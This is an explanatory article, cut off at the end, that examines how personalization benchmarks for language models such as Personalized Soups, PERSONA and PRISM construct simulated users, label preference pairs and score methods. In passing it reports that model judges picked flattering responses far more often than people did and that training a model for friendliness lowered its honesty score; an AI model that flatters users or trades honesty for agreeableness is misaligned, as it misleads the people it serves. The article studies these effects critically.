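# What Synthetic-Persona Benchmarks for Personalized Language Models Assume About Their Users

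## What a personalization benchmark must decide before it measures anything

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. Developers then train it further to give answers that people rate highly, and they usually treat all the ratings as if they came from one person. Personalizing a model means dropping that assumption, so that two people who ask the same question may get different answers. Companies already do this, mostly by adding facts about the user to the instructions that the model receives with each question. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls personalization a standard feature of services that hundreds of millions of people use.

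A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For arithmetic, a list of questions with right answers is enough. Personalization is harder to test because the right answer depends on who is asking, so the benchmark needs many users with different preferences. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a method has learned one person's taste or just what everybody likes. The benchmark also needs many prompts (the texts users send to the model), because one choice reveals little about a person and the method must be tested on predicting that person's choices on new prompts. Finally, it needs a record of who preferred what, because without names, a disagreement between two people looks the same as one person being inconsistent.

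The material must also leave room for disagreement, because ordinary training already captures preferences that everyone shares (Dong, Hu and colleagues, *When Personalization Meets Reality*, 2025). *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) therefore asks for open-ended prompts that each have several good responses. It is one of four widely used benchmarks, along with Personalized Soups (2023), PERSONA (2024) and LaMP (2023). LaMP uses the histories of real authors, while the other three construct their users.

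The basic unit of data is the *preference pair*, which consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label saying which one a given user prefers. Researchers train a *reward model* on many such pairs to give any response a score that predicts how much people will prefer it. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, in which a response with score r₁ beats one with score r₂ with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. A *pooled model* is trained on everyone's preferences together, without information about whose they are. A personalized reward model also takes the user as an input, so its score depends on the prompt, the response and the person. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets up the problem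 this way.

A benchmark without real users needs something to stand in for them. A *persona* is a description of a user (demographics, traits, values, tastes) that researchers give to a language model so that it answers or judges as that user would. A *synthetic persona* is one that a procedure or a model generated and that describes no actual person. A *simulated user* is any program that gives preferences in place of a person, whether it is a model playing a persona or a scoring formula with no description attached. A *model judge* is a language model that decides which of two responses is better, sometimes on behalf of a persona.

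### Three reasons to prefer the same answer

Users can disagree over a response for different reasons. In a *style difference*, two users want the same content expressed differently, for example in tone, length or technical level. In a *context difference*, they want different content because their circumstances, knowledge or tasks differ, and each might want what the other wants if they swapped situations. In a *value difference*, they would want different content even in the same circumstances, because they disagree about what is good, right or important.

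Human preference data contain much of the first two. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. It found diverging preferences in over 30% of the examples and sorted samples of them by cause. Length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other. Requests that could be read in two ways accounted for 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses accounted for 14% and 24%, so annotators overlooking mistakes can't explain most of the disagreement. None of the paper's ten causes is a clash of values as such, though disagreements over whether a model should refuse a request come close.

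But the researchers found these causes by reading the pairs, which is a limited method. For instance, they classify technical complexity as style but explain it by users' different backgrounds and goals, which sounds more like context.

A single choice between two responses reveals little about why the user made it. Suppose a user asks whether to borrow money for a sister's wedding. One response spends several kind paragraphs explaining that supporting a sister at her wedding is worth a modest loan. The other advises against borrowing in two frank sentences, because the party is optional but the debt would have to be repaid. The user prefers the first, which could be because of its length, its kindness or its advice.

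The user may prefer the first answer for its style, because they like a warm tone and would have been just as happy with the opposite advice if it were written gently. The reason may instead be context. Perhaps the user has a steady salary and no debts, which they never mentioned, and can afford the loan. Most people in that position would find the first answer more useful. Or the reason may be a value, the belief that siblings owe each other this kind of help even when it hurts. The label on the pair is the same in all three cases, and a thousand more pairs built the same way would not show which explanation is right.

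Two altered pairs would separate them. The first swaps the tones, so the kind, long response advises against the loan and the curt one advises for it. The second keeps the original responses but adds two overdue credit cards to the question.

| Why the user chose the kind answer | Choice when the tones are swapped | Choice when the question mentions overdue cards |
|---|---|---|
| Likes a warm tone | Kind ("don't borrow") | Kind ("borrow") |
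| Can afford the loan | Curt ("borrow") | Curt ("don't borrow") |
| Believes in family duty | Curt ("borrow") | Kind ("borrow") |

Real people will be harder to sort. Someone may like warm answers and also believe in family duty, and a firm believer in family duty may still decide that two overdue cards outweigh it. The second test also requires the user to judge advice meant for someone in a different position. Because the warm responses are always longer, separating the effects of warmth and length would require another pair that includes a short, warm response.

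Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built pairs on this principle because a simple correlation between a feature and a preference can't separate the feature's effect from the effects of whatever accompanies it. They had a language model rewrite a response to exaggerate one feature, such as length or jargon, and then rewrite the result to reverse the change. Each pair consisted of these two rewrites, so both responses shared the rewriter's side effects. Three people judged each pair, and there were 100 pairs for each of five features.

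The reward models and model judges in the study disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Model judges picked the flattering response roughly 75 to 85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time. This is a concern when a model judge stands in for the wedding user, because it may favor the agreeable answer whichever user it is playing. All five features concern the manner of a response, or something close to it, so the study leaves open how well such rewriting would isolate a belief about family duty.

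### A utility for user i

A simple formula makes it easier to compare what different benchmarks can detect. It is this reference's own device and comes from none of the papers. The utility of a response for user i is:

> shared quality + (i's style weights × style of the response) + fit to i's circumstances + (i's value weights × the stance taken) + noise

Shared quality is what everyone appreciates, such as getting the facts right. The weights measure how strongly user i likes or dislikes each feature. Noise covers slips, moods and near-ties. Adding the terms is a simplification, since a sense of duty may outweigh a small debt but not a large one, but it is adequate for keeping track of them.

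A preference pair provides information only about the differences between its two responses. If both responses in every pair are equally warm, the style term cancels and the labels provide no information about the user's taste for warmth, however strong it is. Correlated features cause a subtler problem. Suppose that warm responses always favour the family and frank ones never do, and score each response 1 or 0 on warmth and on family-mindedness. The difference in utility between a warm response and a frank one is then the style weight plus the value weight, and the data can identify only that sum.

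Suppose Ana has a style weight of 2 and a value weight of 0, Ben has the reverse, and quality and circumstances are equal. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, each of them picks the warm, family-minded response 88% of the time, so no number of such pairs can distinguish them. Swapping the tones in one pair makes the gap between the responses equal to the style weight minus the value weight, so Ana still picks the warm response 88% of the time, but Ben picks it 12% of the time. In general, a benchmark can estimate a term only if it lets that term vary independently of the others.

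To separate shared quality from one person's taste, a benchmark needs several people to judge the same pair. To separate circumstances from values, it needs either users who share a situation or one user who judges in several situations. To measure the noise, it needs to give the same person the same choice again. *Human self-consistency* is how often a person's own judgements agree when they are repeated or elicited in a different way, and it serves as the ceiling for predicting that person.

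Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a person who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some users would want their faith affirmed and others a secular reply, but if the model never produces the religious version, comparing its responses can't show who wants it. To see how common this is, they surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared the answers people chose with those of 21 language models. They used two broad axes from research on world values, traditional versus secular and security versus self-expression. People's preferences spread widely over both axes, while the models' English answers clustered in the secular, self-expressive corner, which matched 41% of the human preferences.

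Then they tested what this does to learning. They took the prompts from PRISM, a dataset of human ratings, and made the preference in the labels as uniform as they could by replacing the original labels with those of a model judge, which was meant to always pick, say, the more traditional response. Models trained on PRISM's original responses with these new labels hardly moved towards the chosen value, beating the untrained models at rates close to chance. When the responses instead came from one model told to write four at a time that represented diverse values, the win rates after training rose to around 70 to 90%. The judge agreed with hand labels 86% of the time on the first axis and 78% on the second, but the same judge labelled every version, so the contrast comes from the candidate responses.

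### Five choices, and how PRISM made them

Anyone who builds a benchmark has to choose its users, prompts, candidate responses, labels and score. Users may be recruited or constructed. Builders who construct them must also pick the *preference dimensions*, the named axes, such as brevity or expertise, along which users are supposed to differ. The prompts limit how much each kind of difference can matter. Users' values, for example, have little bearing on a request for a pasta recipe. The candidate responses determine which features vary and which vary together. Labels can come from the person, from a model judge playing a persona, or from a formula. The score defines success, for example as predicting a user's labels or as writing new responses that a judge prefers. Builders must also decide whether to average the score over users, since a good average can hide poor results for an individual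 user.

PRISM, the main human dataset in this field, illustrates most of these choices with real people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website for paid studies. They matched samples of 300 in Britain and the United States to the census on age, sex and ethnicity, and ran 33 smaller national studies elsewhere. Each participant first filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted an AI system to behave. Everyone took part in English, and the sample leans White, Western and educated.

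The participants wrote their own prompts. The researchers asked each for six conversations, with two on any topic, two on something that mattered to them, such as work, religion or family, and two on something people around them would dispute. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The conversation then continued with the participant's favourite model. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, each tied to a profile of the person who gave it.

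PRISM has no official score, but its analysis suggests how much room there is for personalization. In the American sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being the favourite when it appeared beside three others. Surface features, including length, formatting and refusals, explained about 6% of the variation in ratings. The other 94% should not be credited to values alone, because it also includes the quality of the content, people's circumstances, how they use the rating slider, and noise. PRISM also told the models to stay within 50 words so that length would not distort the ratings, and this limit left less room for style to vary.

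PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, which makes the data lifelike but leaves each prompt with one rater, whose scores mix shared judgments of quality with personal taste. Comparing similar prompts partly solves this. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues found clusters of near-identical prompts, including one around "Does God exist?" with seven religious and seven irreligious participants, and people's preferences still differed within such clusters. But the median participant held six conversations, which Dong and colleagues consider too few for modelling individuals. The later Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected with their more varied responses, partly addresses both problems. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people, a median of 26 conversations each, and 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged.

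### Why simulate users at all

Human evaluation is hard to rely on while developing a personalization method, because a researcher wants to test the method after every change. Zollo and colleagues call human evaluation a gold standard, but also impractical or even impossible to obtain throughout development. A single study can be affordable. PRISM paid £9 an hour for about 70 minutes, or roughly £16,000 in wages for 1,500 people. Researchers can also return to the same people, as Kirk, Liu and colleagues did with 530 PRISM participants, but that was two years later.

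*COPE* (2026) presents a method that keeps updating its picture of each user as feedback arrives. One training run takes 256 users through 51 interactions each, about 13,000 exchanges, and every competing method needs a run of the same size. The paper gives cost as a reason for using simulated users, and adds that a system that stores a lasting representation of a real person needs careful privacy protection. Privacy also limits the use of existing data. Dong and colleagues note that some researchers scraped personal histories from Reddit and Twitter but could not release them.

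The third and probably strongest argument for simulated users is repeatability. The same simulated user can test two methods under identical conditions, without fatigue or memory of the first. *COPE* fixes the questions and marking criteria before the interaction starts, so a difference in score is easier to trace to the method.

Defenders of simulation don't claim that the users are lifelike. Zollo and colleagues, for example, disclaim high-fidelity depiction of human behaviour and compare their benchmark to ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that enabled much of the progress in computer vision. They argue that sorting 120 breeds of dog is an odd task, but methods that got better at it also got better at other tasks. The analogy is fair, but it holds for personalization only if simulated users differ from one another in the ways real users do. A method that excels at learning which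 users like short answers may be no use for learning which users believe in family duty.

Adding a human annotator does not remove that dependence. *COPE* leaves validation with real users to later work, but reports a check in which a human annotator compared 204 pairs of responses without seeing the simulator's scores. The annotator preferred the new method's response 120 times and its rival's 36 times, with 48 ties. The paper concludes that the method adapts to human preferences. However, the annotator worked from a constructed user's demographics and listed tastes, so the preferences were still those of a profile.

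## Personalized Soups: preferences written as three pairs of opposites

The quickest way to construct a user is to write down what the user likes. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) did this in *Personalized Soups* with six one-sentence instructions, arranged as three pairs of opposites. They mainly wanted to test a new training method, but other researchers soon adopted their data as a benchmark.

| Preference dimension | Option A | Option B |
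|---|---|---|
| Expertise | An elementary school student can easily understand the response | Only a PhD student in the specific field could understand it |
| Informativeness | Concise and to the point | Very informative, with no background missing |
| Tone (the paper's "style") | Friendly, witty and humorous, like a close friend | Unfriendly |

Each simulated user takes one option from each pair, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 users, named AAA to BBB. User ABA, for example, wants elementary, informative and friendly answers, and has no age, job or opinions.

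### One instruction for writing and for judging

The training data began with 10,000 prompts from GPT4-Alpaca, a collection of requests written for chatbots. For each preference, the language model Tulu-30B wrote two responses to a prompt with that preference attached as an instruction. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, received the same instruction and picked the response that followed it better.

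Tulu-30B wrote both candidates for the same user, so these pairs compared a friendly response with a slightly friendlier one. Reward models trained only on such pairs were less robust in the next stage of training, so Jang and colleagues added a neutral response and a negative one. Each prompt then gave four comparisons: one positive response against the other, positive against neutral, positive against negative, and neutral against negative. GPT-4 decided only the first, since the researchers had fixed the winners of the other three in advance.

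Unlike in the wedding example, where the label left the user's reason open, the reason here is the instruction itself. The data can therefore be used to test whether a method recovers a preference that somebody put there, but not to find out which preferences people have.

### Six policies and a weighted average

Reinforcement learning researchers call the model they are training a *policy*. Jang and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of the six instructions, starting every time from Tulu-7B, a smaller relative of the model that wrote the data. In each round of training the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the policy towards whatever scored well. To serve a particular user, the researchers merged the policies that matched the user's preferences:

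> π* = w₁π₁* + w₂π₂* + … + wₙπₙ*, with w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

Each π stands for the numbers, or parameters, in a trained model, and each w sets how much that policy contributes. The merge works on one parameter at a time and requires no further training. If a parameter is 0.2 in the elementary policy, 0.5 in the concise one and −0.1 in the friendly one, then with equal weights its value is 0.2 in the model for user AAA.

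The main competitor, Prompted-MORL (multi-objective reinforcement learning), uses a single policy for all users. All three of a user's instructions go into the prompt, the reward model scores the response once for each instruction, and the average of the three scores is the reward. The policy must be trained on every combination of preferences, and the number of combinations doubles with each added pair. Ten pairs would give 1,024 combinations, which Personalized Soups could cover with 20 policies.

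The saving depends on the assumption that a person's taste consists of separate parts that a model can learn one by one and add up later. Someone who wants long explanations from a warm assistant but short ones from a cold assistant doesn't fit this assumption.

### How three small verdicts become a win

Jang and colleagues evaluated the methods on 50 open-ended prompts from Koala, a set of test questions for chatbots. For each prompt and each of the eight users, a judge compared answers from two methods on each of the user's three preferences separately, scoring a win as +1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. A method wins the comparison if its three scores add up to more than zero, loses if they add up to less than zero, and ties if they add up to zero. The final win rate is wins / (wins + losses), which leaves out ties.

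One of the prompts asks for an explanation of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. Suppose that, for user AAA, the first method's answer is easier for a child to follow (+1), more long-winded (−1) and friendlier (+1). The sum is +1, so the first method wins. If its answer were instead too technical for any child to follow (−1), but shorter (+1) and funnier (+1), the sum would still be +1 and the method would still win, even though the answer would be useless to a child.

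Every dimension therefore counts equally for every user, and the eight users' weights in the utility formula differ only in sign. Margins don't matter either, since one narrow win and two ties count as much as three clear wins.

The paper compares six methods. The figures below are each method's average win rate against the other five.

| Method | GPT-4 as judge | Crowdworkers as judges |
|---|---|---|
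| Tulu-7B with no information about preferences | 44.04% | 42.36% |
| Ordinary training on what GPT-4 finds generally better | 43.57% | 46.71% |
| Tulu-7B with the instructions in its prompt | 51.68% | 44.74% |
| Tulu-7B trained to imitate the responses GPT-4 chose | 52.99% | 52.20% |
| Prompted-MORL | 52.49% | 58.70% |
| Personalized Soups | 55.23% | 55.29% |

Personalized Soups ranks first when GPT-4 is the judge, but Prompted-MORL ranks above it when the 24 crowdworkers judge. In direct comparisons against Prompted-MORL, GPT-4 gave Personalized Soups 174 wins, 154 losses and 72 ties, a win rate of 53.04%. The crowdworkers, who judged about 30 prompts per user, gave it 67 wins, 86 losses and 87 ties, a win rate of 43.79%.

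These differences are small enough to be due to chance. If the two methods were equally good and all comparisons were independent, the GPT-4 figure would fall between about 45% and 55% in 19 cases out of 20, and the human figure between about 42% and 58%. Both results are inside those ranges. The true uncertainty is larger, because the same prompts recur for all eight users. Some human win rates in the main results also don't match the counts in the appendix. Recalculating the averages from those counts gives 57.2% for Prompted-MORL and 54.2% for Personalized Soups, which leaves their order unchanged.

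The right-hand column records which answer crowdworkers thought better met a criterion they were given, not which answer they liked. GPT-4 had the same task. A crowdworker who disliked jokes still had to choose the funnier answer when the assigned user wanted humour. The verdicts show whether people can recognise friendliness or brevity in a response, but nobody in the study reported wanting either. The human check in *COPE* had the same limit.

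### What the evaluation leaves out

Jang and colleagues edited some of the prompts to remove individual preferences. For instance, they removed a request for an elementary-level response because they also wanted to test expert-level responses to that prompt. This is sensible for their purpose, since a prompt that asks for simple language would conflict with the preferences of half the users, but it also deletes rare evidence of what somebody needed.

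Other clues about the writer remain in the prompts. In one, a person lists skills in remote sensing, machine learning and water resources and asks which jobs and projects would suit them, but for four of the eight users, the better answer is the one an elementary school student can follow more easily. In another, someone who needs to learn English asks for an exercise, yet four users want a reply that only a PhD student could understand.

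Accuracy is not one of the scoring criteria. In one answer printed in the paper, Personalized Soups responds to the question of whether a banana is a fruit or a herb by saying that the ancient Greeks and Romans sent love letters inside bananas. A judge may well mark such an answer down, but the criteria don't require it. When Jang and colleagues instead had GPT-4 choose the generally more helpful answer, ordinary training did best. Personalized Soups scored about the same as Tulu-7B without further training, and putting the instructions in the prompt did clearly worse.

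The researchers also used the 50 prompts to choose which saved version of each policy to keep, picking the one with the highest average reward. This probably inflates the trained policies' results relative to prompting.

### Is expertise a taste or a circumstance?

Length and tone are fairly clearly matters of style, but expertise is harder to classify. A ten-year-old and a lung specialist who ask about sarcoidosis want different answers because they know different things. This is a difference in context, since the child would want the specialist's answer if she grew up to be a lung specialist. But a specialist might also ask for plain language because she enjoys it, which would be a matter of style.

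Later researchers mostly treat Personalized Soups as a dataset of style preferences. Xie and colleagues describe all three dimensions as "contrasting styles". *BAPO* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) does the same, and contrasts the dataset with another whose preferences concern domains such as business or literature.

Expertise behaves like a taste in this benchmark, because each user's level never changes and the users have no circumstances for an answer to fit. It is the one dimension that resembles context, and it was presumably included because people know different things. But user BAA is a PhD student in the specific field of every question, and the 50 prompts cover fields including bank capital, antennas, TypeScript and holidays in Switzerland. A real specialist would be a layperson on most of them and would want a different level from one prompt to the next. The word "only" in the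 instruction is also odd, because specialists want answers they can understand, but rarely ones that other people can't.

Length raises a similar problem. *EXACT* (2026), which presents a method for personalizing responses as the model writes them, includes case studies in which the same user prefers detail on one topic and brevity on another. A synthetic user defined as preferring concise responses can't vary by topic in this way.

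Still, the dimensions aren't arbitrary. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues had a model extract preference axes from instructions that real participants had written for an AI system, then grouped the axes into six clusters. One cluster is mainly about how much the assistant should say. One example axis runs from warm and human-like to cold and impersonal. This is close to the tone dimension, but impersonal isn't the same as unfriendly, and plenty of people who dislike chatty software don't want it to be rude.

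### Why no value difference can appear

None of the eight users can hold values, because their instructions cover only the level, length and tone of a response. The judge has only these instructions when choosing for a user.

A few prompts touch on contested questions. One asks how much of a threat climate change is and what to do about it, and another asks whether a boy and a girl can ever be just friends. If one answer on climate recommends a carbon tax and the other recommends more nuclear power, the verdict for user AAA depends on which answer is simpler, shorter and friendlier. Swapping the two recommendations while keeping the manner of each answer should leave the verdict unchanged for all eight users, because every value weight in the utility formula is zero.

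Training a model on a style preference can still change the content of its answers. Lee and colleagues used a standard method to train a small model, Phi-3-mini, on one preference at a time from this dataset. Training for concision lowered its score on humanities questions. Training for friendliness markedly lowered its score on a test of honesty, although no user in the data asked for less honesty.

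The experiments test preferences about level, length and tone, which are far from the paper's stated motivation. Jang and colleagues write that preferences vary in semantics as well as aesthetics, and they cite opinion-poll research on whose views language models express. In their conclusion, they warn that training on general preferences may ignore individual values.

### "Pre-defined", but cheap to extend

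The abstract of "Personalized Soups" describes the dimensions as based on what users declare desirable, but the researchers wrote every instruction used in the experiments. They acknowledge that the preferences "have been pre-defined to measure the performance of different methodologies", and that real people may not be limited to such a list and may change their preferences over time.

Personalized Soups responds that its method can add new preferences with little extra training. Its test added two more tones, sassy and sarcastic, which made 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 users. Prompted-MORL had to train again on all 16 combinations, while Personalized Soups needed only two new policies. With GPT-4 as the judge, Personalized Soups won 59.06% of the decided comparisons against Prompted-MORL.

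That answers an objection about cost well, but it does little to answer the objection that researchers choose the dimensions, because someone still has to name a preference before anyone can generate responses for it. The same researchers wrote both additions, and both are tones.

Adding a value would take about as little work. With an instruction to prefer whichever response puts family first, two users could disagree about the wedding loan, provided the candidate responses gave different advice. The method therefore allows for values, but even with a thousand instructions, the benchmark would miss any disagreement among real borrowers that nobody had listed, such as whether a loan between relatives spoils a family.

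Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, similarly argue that it is impractical to list every dimension along which users differ. *P-GenRM* objects to reducing preferences that vary with the situation to a small, fixed set of principles. It instead proposes a reward model that infers a persona and a scoring rubric for each scenario from the user's preference data. This at least ties the choice of criteria more closely to that data.

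### Later uses of the dataset

Li and colleagues used the dataset despite their complaint, but they turned each of the six instructions into a separate user, so eight users with three preferences each became six users with one each. User 3 now wants concise answers and has no view on level or tone. After removing duplicates, they had 53,471 comparisons, between 8,239 and 9,356 per user. Dong and colleagues also worked with six users and attributed the users' near-total disagreement to the deliberate use of opposites.

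Li and colleagues gave their model only a user number and the labels, so it had to learn each user's preference from them. On 50 Koala prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, it beat a pooled model 90.94% of the time on average, and every time for the concise, friendly and unfriendly users. It also beat the original model 70.24% of the time, even though that model had the user's instruction in its prompt.

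The same paper reports a much smaller advantage on PRISM, where the personalized models beat the comparison model in 62% to 66% of samples, with GPT-4o judging in the role of each participant. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, because on PRISM the comparison model also received a description of each user. Still, one would expect a gap this large between the results if preferences that are always consistent and extreme are easier to learn than a real person's.

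*PAD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reused the evaluation prompts to test whether its method could handle "customized" preferences it had not been trained on. The preferences were expert, informative and creative, each with an opposite, which again made eight combinations. Though new to the model, two of the three dimensions came almost directly from the 2023 list.

*FaST* (2025) has a model judge score single responses from 0 to 5 on the same three dimensions. Satisfying one dimension and contradicting none earns 3 points, satisfying two earns 4 and satisfying all three earns 5. A single contradiction lowers the score to 2, so the short, funny answer that a child can't understand would score poorly. This fixes one weakness of the original formula, but the three dimensions still count equally for every user.

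The data remained in use in 2026. *PersonaVLM* (2026) includes a test of 1,800 cases, 600 for each dimension, each with a prompt, a profile, a response that fits the profile and one that doesn't. *Spectral Souping* (2026) keeps the idea of training specialized policies first and adapting to the user afterwards, but one of its experiments starts from the profiles of 68 real people.

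## PERSONA: users generated from census data and played by GPT-4

In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) gave their users an age, a job and opinions, which those in Personalized Soups lack. They built 1,586 synthetic personas from American census data and used GPT-4 to express the personas' preferences, which produced 317,200 preference pairs. They wanted to test *pluralistic alignment*, the attempt to make models serve people with conflicting values instead of one average user. They chose simulated users over real participants like PRISM's so that the tests would be repeatable.

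### One persona, step by step

PERSONA starts from the American Community Survey, for which the US Census Bureau publishes anonymous records of individual respondents. These records show how attributes combine in one person, such as being over 70 and having been born in the Philippines. Ordinary census tables mostly give separate totals for each attribute.

Castricato and colleagues sampled some attributes from these records and asked GPT-4 whether each resulting profile made sense, to filter out cases such as a child earning hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. GPT-4 rejected about 8.5% of the profiles, and the researchers drew replacements. This step may also have removed some profiles that were unusual but plausible, since GPT-4 alone decided which ones to reject.

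The researchers then sampled levels of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) using probabilities from a published questionnaire. They drew core values, quirks and mannerisms from a list they had written by hand. GPT-4 wrote open-ended attributes such as lifestyle, which were difficult to generate by a fixed procedure.

One of the finished personas is a 73-year-old woman, a retired manager who was born in the Philippines and became a US citizen. She has an income of $178,900 and lives with her husband and some related children who are not her own, perhaps grandchildren. She is a liberal, a Democrat and a Christian, and is extremely open and extraverted but not very agreeable. She gardens and often uses hand gestures while speaking, though the gestures are unlikely to affect what she wants from a chatbot.

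The full list has 33 attributes. Castricato and colleagues found that the personas' demographics closely matched the census. But the census survey has no questions about religion or political party, so the match covers the woman's age and birthplace but not the attributes most likely to reflect her values.

### Questions chosen to divide people

Castricato and colleagues took the prompts from PRISM and dropped those that had no question mark or fewer than five words. They then had GPT-4 classify the rest as controversial or not, and removed those that would not produce diverse opinions. This left 3,868 of the original 8,011 prompts. The length rule excludes "Does God exist?", although longer versions of the question could pass.

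The filter favours questions that divide people by their values, and PRISM had already encouraged contested topics. PERSONA's large share of divisive questions therefore results from selection and can't show how often values matter in ordinary use. SynthLabs, the company where the two lead researchers worked, states the criterion more loosely in its *Dataset Card for PERSONAS (Synthetic-Personas)*, requiring only that different personas could answer a question differently. Read generously, this version would not exclude the pasta recipe.

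A divisive question also may not produce a pair of responses that users disagree about, since two responses about abortion may present the same arguments in the same balanced way.

### Personas who never asked the question

Castricato and colleagues paired prompts with personas at random, so a question written by a PRISM participant goes to a persona with no connection to that participant. They did this to prevent what they call superficial alignment. If one group asks about a topic more than others do, a model could learn to guess the group from the topic and give that group's usual opinion. With random pairing, a method has to get information about the user in some other way, such as by asking.

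This is a good reason, but the choice makes the benchmark poorly suited to testing whether an answer fits a user's situation, because the person who wrote a question and the persona who receives it have different circumstances. Suppose the question about borrowing for a sister's wedding were among the prompts. Its writer would have a bank balance and a sister's wedding to pay for, while the retired manager who receives it in PERSONA has a bank balance but no wedding to pay for.

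The problem is clearer in another published persona, a ten-year-old third grader whose political views are listed as "Too young to have political views". Like every persona in the dataset, she has 200 preference pairs, all on questions that GPT-4 judged controversial.

### How a preference pair gets its label

For each pair, GPT-4 first answers the question without seeing the persona. Castricato and colleagues treat this default answer as suited to a "representative" user. GPT-4 then receives the profile, criticises the answer from the persona's point of view and rewrites it. The dataset records the rewrite as the persona's preference without a person or GPT-4 in character choosing between the two answers at this stage, because the researchers assume that a persona will always prefer the version written for it.

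The rewriting instructions, which the paper prints in full, add a preference that appears in no profile. They describe every persona as someone who prefers short answers and will hate a long one. They require the revision to be shorter than the original and warn GPT-4, "If you make it longer you are a BAD CHATGPT." The revision must also be subtle and not refer directly to the persona's attributes.

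The two responses in a pair therefore differ in several ways at once.

| | Default answer (labelled worse) | Rewrite (labelled better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 saw the persona | No | Yes |
| GPT-4 criticised and revised it | No | Yes |
| Length | Longer | Shorter, if GPT-4 obeyed |
| Position on the question | Whatever GPT-4 says by default | May or may not change |

Suppose the default answer to the wedding question is four balanced paragraphs long, and the rewrite for the retired manager argues for helping family in two. The label marks the rewrite as her preferred response. She might prefer it because she believes in family duty, because she likes short answers, or because a second draft is often better than a first. The case of Ana and Ben had the same ambiguity, but here it affects the whole dataset. If GPT-4 always followed the length rule, a program could get every label right by picking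 the shorter response and ignoring the profile.

The length cap was probably meant to stop the rewrite from winning just because it was longer, since rewrites tend to grow and model judges often favour longer answers. But always making the preferred response shorter replaces a bias toward long answers with a bias toward short ones. Keeping the two responses equally long would have avoided both.

The dataset also has no cases where two personas disagree over the same two responses. On average, about 79 personas receive each training question, but each gets its own rewrite. A more demanding design would compare the answer written for the retired manager with one written for a different persona, such as a young conservative. Both would be revised drafts of similar length, so a method would need information about which user it was serving to predict the label.

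### Why 96% agreement is GPT-4 agreeing with itself

To check the assumption behind the labels, Castricato and colleagues had GPT-4 play the persona and choose between the two responses. It chose the rewrite 96% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 3.2 points under the Bradley–Terry formula. If that rate holds for the whole dataset, GPT-4 playing the persona would disagree with the recorded label in about 12,700 of the 317,200 pairs.

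The 96% figure is high partly because GPT-4 used the same profile both to write a response the woman would like and to judge whether she would like it. If GPT-4 misjudges what retired Filipino-American Democrats want, it makes the same mistake in both steps, and the figure is unaffected.

PERSONA does not report two easy comparisons that would make the 96% figure more informative. GPT-4 could judge the same pairs while playing the wrong persona, or with no persona at all. If it still chose the rewrite about 96% of the time, the profile would have nothing to do with the choice. If the rate fell to 60%, one could at least conclude that the rewrites were tailored to particular descriptions.

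Castricato and colleagues say they used a single model throughout because responses from several models would differ in quality, and they wanted to separate a model's ability from its fit to the user. They also wanted to evaluate new methods with the same source of preferences that had produced the data. This makes sense for a repeatable test, but the 96% figure shows only that the source is consistent, not that it resembles any real person.

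### Do the attributes drive the choices?

A persona is useful only if its attributes affect what it prefers. Castricato and colleagues tested this with a leave-one-out analysis. For each attribute, they built 40 personas from three other attributes, then made copies that included the attribute being tested. Both versions judged answers to the same 20 questions, and the researchers measured how much their choices agreed.

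The measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

> kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. Two judges who each choose either option half the time would agree on 50% of pairs by chance, so agreement on 80% of pairs gives a kappa of 0.6 and agreement on 90% gives 0.8. In this analysis, a low kappa means that adding the attribute changed many choices. PERSONA concludes that the persona as a whole shapes the preferences and that no single attribute dominates.

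That finding comes from personas with three or four attributes, and one more attribute probably matters less in a profile of 33. The paper also doesn't report a kappa for the same persona judging the same answers twice, so some of the changed choices may come from inconsistency in the model rather than from the attribute. More fundamentally, the analysis shows how a model's choices change when the description changes, but not whether real people's choices vary with their veteran status or health insurance.

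Another experiment in the paper suggests that many attributes have little bearing on these questions. When models first summarised the parts of a persona relevant to a question, they left out age and lifestyle most often, and different models left out similar attributes.

### Eighty people pretending to be someone else

Castricato and colleagues also recruited 80 people through Prolific and assigned four of them to each of 20 personas. Each participant read ten questions and picked the answer that their persona would prefer. The researchers compared the majority choice of three of the four participants with the choices of GPT-4 and three other models playing the same persona.

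The instructions told participants that the person described might not exist and that they must not answer from their own preferences. Participants also had to justify each choice, and better reasoning earned a larger bonus. This encouraged them to infer answers from the description, as the model must.

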